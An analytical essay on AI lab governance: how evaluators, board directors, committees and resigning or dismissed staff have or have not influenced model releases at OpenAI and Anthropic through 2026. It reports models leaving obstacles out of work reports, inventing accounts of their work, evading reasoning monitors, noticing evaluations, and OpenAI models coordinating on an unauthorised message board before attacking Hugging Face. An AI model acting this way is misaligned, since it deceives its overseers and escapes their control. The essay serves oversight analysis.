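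Earlier commitments may have helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The two problems that stopped it, deception and unreliable behaviour, are among those that OpenAI had promised to treat as blocking concerns after the GPT-4o episode 17 months earlier. By September 2026, OpenAI also ran what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use Astra and similar models internally. This rule covers internal use, not public release, but it shows that OpenAI had begun to let some behavioural tests hold a model back by default. When a failed test stops a model automatically, a worried evaluator no longer has to defy anyone. Staff instead argue earlier, when they decide which tests can block a model and what score counts as failing.

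### How GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later

On October 26, OpenAI published a system card for a smaller related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The card included sections on respecting warnings and not deceiving users. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), 50 days after the company confirmed the cancellation.

The new model still had some of its predecessor's problems. According to OpenAI's own highlights, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through one by one in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was about as aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. It was also better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, and it tightened the conditions under which the model refuses dangerous requests.

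In September, OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its own work, in the lab. In November, it began selling another model with a similar lapse. There may be a good explanation. Leaving out an obstacle is less serious than inventing an account of one's work, and OpenAI did not highlight staying within scope, GPT-6.1 Astra's other problem, among the November model's regressions. Extra monitoring may have made up for the rest. OpenAI may also have changed its standard for release. Jain described GPT-6.1 Astra's failure in words, without giving scores, so outsiders can't compare the two models directly.

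Mowshowitz doubts that matching the old scores is good enough. More capable models take on harder work with less supervision, so the same rate of misbehaviour can do more damage. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its score is a weaker reason for an evaluator to withdraw an objection.

Repeated attempts create a further problem. Suppose an alignment test mistakenly passes a badly flawed version one time in five. A lab that submits a single flawed version will probably catch it. But if the lab revises the model and tries again, and three versions in a row still have the flaw, the chance that at least one of them passes is:

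1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

The real figure would be lower if the test tends to give the same result each time, and revisions should remove some flaws. Still, supporters of the launch need only one version to pass, so the evaluators have to be right about every one. Someone who stops a release should therefore try to settle what the next version has to achieve before the team comes back with new results and a new release date.

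Even on a pessimistic view, the cancellation accomplished something. Users did not get GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had seven more weeks to work on the problem, and it told customers about the remaining weakness when it released the successor.

### The objectors and their results

| Case | Objectors | Formal standing | Type of evidence | Result | Did an objection change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
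| Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers; other staff complained in internal messages | Could assess risks; their supervisor denied that they could advise for or against launch | False and dangerous answers | Limited launch | At most its terms |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers | Advisory | A feeling that the behaviour was slightly off | Launch, then withdrawal | Not the launch, but the rules for later ones |
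| Adult mode, 2025–26 | One vice-president and a unanimous council of outside experts | Advisory | Judgements about harm, later backed by errors in the age checks | Postponed, then shelved | Possibly, along with other causes |
| OpenAI's test security, 2026 | Two employees | No reported power to stop the tests | Gaps in monitoring | Tests went ahead on schedule | No, by the employees' account |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | None known | – | Vulnerabilities the model found | Access for selected organisations only | Unknown |
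| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers, number unknown | Unknown | Two evaluations on which it did worse than its predecessor | Cancelled; successor released seven weeks later | Unknown |

No case clearly passes the test for influence. In most cases where an objection is publicly known, the lab launched the product anyway. Labs have clearly stopped some releases on safety grounds, but the public doesn't know whether anyone had to object. Adult mode is the only case with both known dissenters and a cancelled product, and the cancellation has too many other explanations to be attributed to the dissent.

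The number of objectors explains little about the outcomes. Two reviewers at Google and two employees at OpenAI objected without success, while a council may have had some effect. None of the known objectors held a veto, so these cases can't show whether a veto would have changed the decisions.

The type of evidence seems to explain the outcomes better. For both models that labs held back, colleagues could inspect test results about the model itself. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression, and the employees who wrote about security could point only to missing monitoring. But Bard's reviewers could point to actual bad answers and were still overruled, so showing the problem isn't enough on its own.

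Differences in circumstances could also explain the pattern, even if the evidence had no effect. In 2023 Google believed it was falling behind, and a limited launch of a flawed chatbot risked embarrassment more than catastrophe. In September 2026 OpenAI had a new model on the market, and its chief executive was publicly asking the industry to slow down. But leaders' attitudes can't fully explain the pattern, because the two warnings about testing failed at OpenAI earlier that year.

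### Why the record favours lost arguments

People who lose an argument about safety may talk to a reporter because they hope publicity will persuade the company when their memo did not, or because they want it known that they tried. Those who win have little reason to do so. They still work at the company, the matter is confidential, and a story about how they talked the chief executive out of a launch would embarrass the person whose goodwill they will need the next time they object.

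If failed objections become public more often than successful ones, outsiders can greatly overestimate how often objections fail. Suppose staff at several labs raise 1,000 serious objections and 300 of them change a decision. Outsiders hear about one in five of the 700 failures and one in 50 of the successes. They then know of 140 failures and 6 successes, and conclude that objections fail 96% of the time, when the true figure is 70%. Nobody knows how often either kind actually becomes public, so outsiders can't simply correct for the difference.

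As with Challenger, failed objections are also more likely to be reported if they later seem justified. Reuters published its account of old security warnings after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and former employees said they weren't surprised. The Times wrote about the two emails after the breakouts had made them newsworthy. The public record therefore makes objectors seem less influential and more often right than they are.

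Companies' own announcements have the opposite bias. A lab that stops a release gains little by revealing that its leaders had wanted to launch until an evaluator's repeated objections changed their minds. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra before the company confirmed it. Jain had given the newspaper an interview, so the company was hardly hiding the decision. But without that story, October might have passed without a new model or a public explanation.

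Reporters mostly describe dissenters who changed nothing, so an evaluator who reads only press coverage may conclude that objecting is pointless. Companies mostly describe changed decisions without mentioning dissenters, and an evaluator who reads only those accounts may conclude that objecting is unnecessary. Neither conclusion follows, because both kinds of account tend to leave out the cases that would test them, in which an evaluator objected, an executive gave way and both went back to work.

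Public evidence of staff objections could also become scarcer. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If the three are right, fewer objections will reach reporters or executives, and it would be difficult for outsiders to tell whether quiet staff agreed with a release or were afraid to object.

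## What safety-minded board members can do

Executives can launch a model despite an employee's warning, but they have less freedom to override a director, because the board employs the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts the board in charge of a company's business. A single director can also demand company records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's job, and can sue if the company refuses.

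| What a director can do | Votes needed | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Demand records and question management | One | The director has to know what to ask for |
| Put an objection in the minutes | One | Outsiders rarely see the minutes |
| Delay or stop a release | A majority of the board, or of a committee with that power | The launch may come before the next meeting |
| Remove the chief executive | A majority of the board | Staff and investors may refuse to accept it |

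Only a majority of the board can block a decision, so a lone safety-minded director is still a dissenter, though one with better access to information. That access depends on management, which usually decides what goes into the papers for each meeting. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, 2013) examined the board minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards saw only one option on 99% of the issues. They disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time and asked for more information on 8% of the issues. An AI lab's directors may be more inquisitive, but if management presents only one launch plan, they will also have to come up with alternatives themselves.

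Most boards also meet too rarely for a scheduled meeting to be likely to fall between a worrying test result and a launch. If a board meets every 90 days and the result arrives 14 days before launch, the chance is 14/90, or about 16%. For a committee that meets every 30 days, it is about 47%. Directors can call an emergency meeting, but only if someone tells them about the result.

### The vote to remove Sam Altman

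In November 2023, a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its directors owed their duty to the organisation's mission, not to investors. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. If any one of the four had refused, the board would have split three to three.

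In its public statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner explained more in a 2024 podcast and again under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, took Altman and the company to trial. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report in The Verge that, according to Toner's testimony, the dismissal began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns, and resulted from a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. The board therefore had something like a hidden profile, because Sutskever, the director who saw the most of Altman's management, had doubts for months before the outside directors could compare them with their own.

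Some of those doubts concerned safety reviews. Toner said in the podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well they worked. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman told directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. According to Hagey, Microsoft had also begun testing GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The outside directors learned of this only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour meeting.

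Asking for the paperwork worked because Toner knew which approvals to check. Directors can't ask for the records of a test they haven't been told about, such as the India test.

Directors also learned late about ChatGPT's launch. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a fair defence of the launch, since few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular, but a weaker defence of how little the board was told. Directors who hear only about the launches management considers important can't disagree with management about which ones are important.

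### Two accounts under oath

McCauley testified at the Musk trial that Altman had not been forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the misleading statements at issue included telling another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner had recently published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

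Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and the company argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to weaken a rival. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors had good reason to fire Altman.

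The law firm WilmerHale's review for the new board is a better test of the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Taylor and Summers said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

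Toner's account and the review's conclusion can be reconciled. The directors acted because they thought they could no longer rely on what the chief executive told them, not because they were trying to stop a dangerous model. They had to rely on him for information about safety processes, among other subjects. OpenAI never published the full review, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence about those processes.

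### Why the dismissal lasted only four days

Altman was back within four days, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter in which they told the board to resign and threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Murati and Sutskever, whose complaints had helped bring about the dismissal, also signed. Sutskever, who had cast one of the four votes to dismiss Altman, said publicly that he regretted taking part. The other three directors had lost an ally, and Asch found that an ally who changes sides can undo the effect of having had one.

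Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Taylor and Summers joined. But the departing directors won two concessions: Altman agreed to the outside review, and he didn't get his board seat back until it was over.

The employees had several reasons to revolt. Many of them admired Altman. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without him. And the board never told them what Altman had done. Toner later said staff came to believe they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the company's destruction.

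The directors told almost nobody before they voted to remove Altman, because they expected him to use all his influence against them if he found out. The secrecy protected the vote but left them without allies afterwards. WilmerHale criticised them for acting quickly, without warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to respond. If they had shown staff the evidence about the safety approvals, some might have hesitated to sign the letter demanding his return. But employees with so much at stake might have signed anyway, and we can't tell from one case.

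The episode shows that legal power alone is not enough. The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, and nobody overruled them in court or by a vote. They gave way because they could not run the company without its staff.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A director who doubts a release at OpenAI no longer has to challenge the chief executive. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints those directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates, has checked each condition.

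One condition bars the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security matters, so a director who argues that a delay would cost too much revenue is raising something the board isn't supposed to weigh. Another condition makes the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) part of the foundation's board and lets it require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee can act without finding a broken rule, whereas an employee using a complaint channel usually has to find one.

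Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC. When OpenAI made it an independent committee in September 2024, the other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All four were still directors of the foundation in September 2026. Kolter is the only foundation director who is not on the company's board. He may observe its meetings but not vote.

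The conditions also give the SSC an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. This might mean that every release needs the committee's consent, or only that the committee can intervene when it chooses. In the first case, one member can delay a launch by getting a review postponed, while in the second, the launch goes ahead unless the committee acts in time. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know which reading is correct or how many members must agree.

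Kolter testified in the Musk trial on May 12, 2026, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more data before its final review had ended up delaying a model, and that the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that an objection inside a frontier lab has changed the timing of a release, although he had some interest in showing that his committee mattered. His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee normally sees a model before launch. But he didn't say which models it delayed, for how long, or whether one member had to persuade the others. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

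The delays that followed questions matter more to a lone director than those that followed formal requests, which presumably need the committee's agreement. One member can ask for missing data, and colleagues who favour the launch will find it hard to argue that the committee should decide without it.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra months after Kolter's testimony, so that delay was not one of his two cases. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) credits the company's researchers and doesn't mention the SSC.

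### What critics found in September 2026

Not For Private Gain welcomed the two delays but doubts that the committee can oversee a company of OpenAI's size. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them. OpenAI did agree to provide the staff and resources the committee reasonably needs. At the trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

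The Hugging Face breach shows what such a committee can miss. On the day Kolter testified, OpenAI's models began exchanging messages on an improvised, unauthorised internal message board. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models attacked Hugging Face in July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this beforehand. Two employees wrote to executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring these tests, and a committee with even one full-time investigator might have heard from them too.

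The critics also question the directors' independence. By their count, six of the foundation's ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's company, for example, runs a chatbot platform that is a large OpenAI customer. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board, and it had not done so by September.

The critics campaigned against the terms of the restructuring, and much of their case rests on what OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The SSC may have help that nobody has announced. The critics acknowledge these gaps and ask OpenAI to provide the missing information in the annual public report the agreements require.

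### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors and can remove them, using a special share with no economic value. The trust has five seats, and its trustees hold no equity in Anthropic. The trust can't halt a model itself. A trustee who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the other trustees, who would then have to persuade or replace the directors, and the model could easily launch before they finished.

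Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports this view, though they could still choose directors who are known for it.

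A vacant seat can eliminate the trust's majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October, before the company sold shares to the public. The trust elected four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' directors included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The chief executive broke ties, so if the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to launch it, Dario Amodei would have decided. The rule may have changed since, because loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before the sale.

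The public offering gave the founders more formal power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. On paper, the trust controls the majority of the board and the founders control the rest.

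Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's rules formalize something like what happened at OpenAI in 2023. Trustees would at least know in advance whose support they need, but they could be reluctant to confront popular founders because they might lose.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. With only two members, either can deadlock the committee by disagreeing. The SSC can halt releases, but the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't give Anthropic's committee a similar power.

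An Anthropic director also has weaker legal grounds for resisting financial arguments than an OpenAI director. Anthropic's directors have to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). A director can argue that safety outweighs the cost of a delay, but colleagues may legitimately give the cost more weight.

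No public case shows the trust or its directors changing a release. Amodei himself announced the pause on general releases in November 2026, and the company's policy lets the chief executive hold back a model without asking the board.

### What happens to directors who dissent

Researchers can rarely study dissent on boards because most boards keep their votes private. China is an exception because its listed companies have had to disclose independent directors' dissent since the end of 2004. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao used these records from 2004 to 2012 in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016). Directors on the same board voted on the same proposals, so the researchers could compare a dissenter with colleagues who had seen the same documents.

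Younger directors, and others with more reputation to gain or lose, dissented more often. Dissenters later received more outside opportunities and were less likely to be penalized by regulators. Dissent improved the companies' governance mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators learned of it and reacted.

 

In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna also used Chinese data but found worse career outcomes for dissenters, who were more likely to leave the market for directorships altogether. Directors tended to dissent in the last 60 days before they or the board's chair departed, when they had less of a relationship left to protect.

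The two studies measure careers differently, so both may be partly right. Neither supports relying on directors to speak up early when doing so would hurt them. The benefit that Jiang and colleagues found would also be harder to obtain at a lab, because shareholders and regulators can't react to a dissent they never hear about.

### Whether one unusual director is heard less than three

Most research on this question concerns women on boards dominated by men. Alison Konrad, Vicki Kramer and Sumru Erkut interviewed 50 women directors for *Critical Mass* (2008). Many said a lone woman was easy to ignore or treat as a representative of all women, and that this largely stopped once a board had three women. Schwartz-Ziv later found in Israeli board minutes that boards were about twice as likely to request more information or take an initiative when at least three men and three women attended.

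Simple arithmetic could produce some of this advantage. Suppose a board has seven members, a delay needs four votes, and each director who isn't already committed to it agrees with probability 0.3. One safety-minded director needs three of the other six, and gets them 26% of the time. Two such directors need two of the other five, and succeed 47% of the time. Three need only one of the other four:

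1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

Vote counts can't explain the requests for information, though, because a director doesn't need four votes to ask a question. Directors may be more willing to ask when they aren't alone. But boards that appoint several women may differ from other boards in other ways, and a director who stands out for an opinion about AI risk may be treated differently from one who stands out for her sex. Three is therefore only a reasonable guess for a lab's board.

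### Making a board seat usable before a launch

The delays that Kolter described required less of other people than the dismissal of Altman did. A two-week delay doesn't force staff to choose between their chief executive and their board, or threaten the value of their shares. A director who doubts a release should therefore usually ask for time and a specific test before questioning anyone's fitness to lead. That won't help if the director doubts that management tells the truth, since any answer would come from management.

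A director in that position needs another source of information. The SSC could have its own technical staff, read the testers' reports before executives summarise them, and meet evaluators without their managers present. Those meetings would also let evaluators raise objections with someone who has a vote before the decision is made.

The lab also has to hold a release until the board committee's questions are answered. Otherwise, executives can avoid a question by delaying their answer until the model is out. The wait can give even one director the few days needed to find a second vote. The committee would need a deadline for its own decisions, so that a director couldn't hold up a useful model indefinitely by asking for more reports.

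Before dismissing a chief executive, directors need a successor whom staff would accept and an explanation they can give on the first day. OpenAI's directors had neither ready when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. By the time they might have provided them, most employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

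## Dismissal, resignation and going public

The OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in November 2023 acted together, and they got their chief executive, Sam Altman, back. Someone who objects alone can lose colleagues' goodwill, a place on a committee or a job, just as three of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats. People who expect such losses may keep quiet, so a lab may not hear their objections.

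### How groups treat a member who won't give in

The social psychologist Stanley Schachter studied the mildest of these costs in *Deviation, Rejection, and Communication* (1951). He set up 32 clubs of male college students, and at the first meeting each club discussed how to treat a young delinquent named Johnny Rocco. Most members favoured leniency. Three people in each club were working for Schachter. One agreed with the majority throughout, another demanded harsh punishment but let the others persuade him, and the third demanded it to the end.

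In Schachter's experiment, club members at first directed much of their talk at the man who kept dissenting. In some clubs, the members who disliked him most later gave up and talked to him less. Schachter then asked everyone whom they would want to keep if the club had to shrink, and they ranked the persistent dissenter lowest. They also tended to nominate him for the correspondence committee, the dullest one. The man who started with the same opinion but dropped it was about as popular as the man who always agreed. In 2014 Wesselmann and colleagues repeated the experiment and reproduced only some of the results. The club members were also new acquaintances with nothing at stake.

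Moscovici found that a minority has to hold its position consistently to persuade anyone, but doing so made a man unwelcome in the clubs Schachter studied. An evaluator who repeats an objection at every release may stop being invited to meetings, though one who drops the objection can expect colleagues to forgive it quickly.

Employees who report fraud have faced much worse consequences. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. Those employees were accusing their companies of breaking the law, which is a more hostile act than arguing for another month of testing.

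### Leaving and speaking up

When an organisation goes wrong, its members can leave, or they can stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The possibility of exit can give voice more weight, because managers who ignore a complaint may lose the person who made it.

A leading researcher who threatens to resign over a release has to convince executives that a concession would make resignation less likely. Suppose a two-week delay would cost the lab $20 million and losing the researcher would cost it $50 million. If executives think that refusing the delay makes the researcher 60 percentage points more likely to leave, refusing has an expected cost of $30 million and they should agree to wait. If they think the researcher has a 90% chance of leaving whatever they do, the threat gives them no reason to delay.

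Hirschman thought that some of the American officials who opposed the Vietnam War had given up the threat of resignation. By agreeing to voice their doubts as members of the team, they let their colleagues assume they would not resign in protest. George Ball's colleagues could tolerate his memoranda partly because they expected him to stay in his job.

An objector who carries out a threat to resign has no part in the next decision, and Hirschman warned that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. The seven reviewers in the earlier example object to 40% of unsafe models on average. If two of them each object to 80% and the other five each object to 24%, and two objections are enough to block a release, the committee stops 89% of unsafe models. If those two resign and the lab replaces them with people like the other five, the committee stops 53%.

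Unlike a customer who switches brands, a researcher who resigns over a dangerous model can also still be affected by it. Hirschman saw this as a reason to stay and argue, and it is also a reason for people who leave to keep arguing in public.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

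A week later the three published a letter to the SSC, SAG and another advisory body, the Mission Advisory Council, and described in separate posts what OpenAI had told them. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, but gave him no examples and put nothing in writing. Balesni was told that he had talked too much to outside safety groups, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to the people who monitor them. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

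OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that the company had given her access for recruiting, that IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of it. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their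 Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had investigated the breach with METR.

Outsiders can't settle this. Some people use disappearing messages as a sensible precaution and others use them to hide leaks, and OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish a personnel investigation. The dismissal of the vice-president who had opposed adult mode left the same uncertainty.

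The three don't say in their letter that they had opposed a particular release, so their case is weak evidence about what happens to someone who argues against one. It is more relevant to the earlier stage, when an evaluator is checking whether a worrying result is real. The evaluator may need to ask an expert at another organisation, and OpenAI's staff now have reason to wonder which conversations could get them fired.

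Almost everything known about the effect on colleagues comes from the three researchers. They write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. Even if that is true, employees act on what they believe about the dismissals. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that talking to METR ended Korbak's career will probably talk to METR less.

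The executive who makes the release decision also loses information when people keep quiet. In the earlier example, each of seven reviewers objects to 40% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, and the model is equally likely to be either. If all seven approve, the odds that it is safe are:

(0.95/0.6)⁷ ≈ 25

Now suppose that half of those who would have objected keep their doubts to themselves. Each reviewer then objects to 20% of unsafe models and 2.5% of safe ones, and unanimous approval is worth much less:

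(0.975/0.8)⁷ ≈ 4

An executive who doesn't know that reviewers have become more cautious will interpret the second silence the same way as the first, and think the risk is about 4% when it is 20%.

The three researchers feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it included METR in its embedded assessments. Altman had promised such access on September 12, before the dismissals, so the letter may not have influenced that decision.

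The dismissals also gave members of Congress a reason to question OpenAI. On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked the company to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models on hold until independent oversight exists. Constantin reports that they also asked about the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had left those warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar, which the lawmakers could tell because the warnings had since reached a newspaper.

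### Two resignations

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of GPT-4o's launch. He wrote on X that he had for some time disagreed with the leadership about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023.

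Within weeks, OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, moved its members to other groups, and stopped enforcing agreements that barred former employees from criticising it. On May 28 the board set up the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its first members. In June OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's new voice mode by about a month, partly to improve the model's ability to refuse certain content.

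Leike's resignation probably did not cause all of these. The change to the agreements is better explained by a report the news site Vox had just published, which revealed that departing staff risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign. OpenAI gave technical reasons for the voice delay and did not mention Leike. The new committee matters most here, because it later requested the two delays that Zico Kolter described under oath. If the resignation sped up its creation, Leike may have affected releases long after leaving. But the board had been under pressure over safety since November 2023 and might have set up the committee anyway.

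Jacob Coxon was much less senior and reached many more people. He was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the first of seven posts on X. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported more than 100 million views within days. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million by September 13, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. A view means only that X displayed the post to someone.

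*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity to speak. That sacrifice may have made him more believable, as Moscovici's theory predicts. But he objected to the race between the companies rather than to any one model. Anthropic could hardly have kept him by delaying a launch, so his departure gave him no bargaining power over launches.

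Coxon's former colleagues responded quickly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within a few years. Coxon seems to have had the same effect as the ally in Asch's experiments, on a much larger scale, although people who work on alignment may have needed little encouragement to say this.

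According to paddo, Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon but also published a plan under which Anthropic would go on building. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that, four days after the resignation, Amodei argued that slowing down by even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time well. His naming of Coxon is the clearest sign that the resignation influenced what a lab's leader said. It also shows that a chief executive can agree with a dissenter without giving up much, extending Crano's leniency contract even to someone who has just left.

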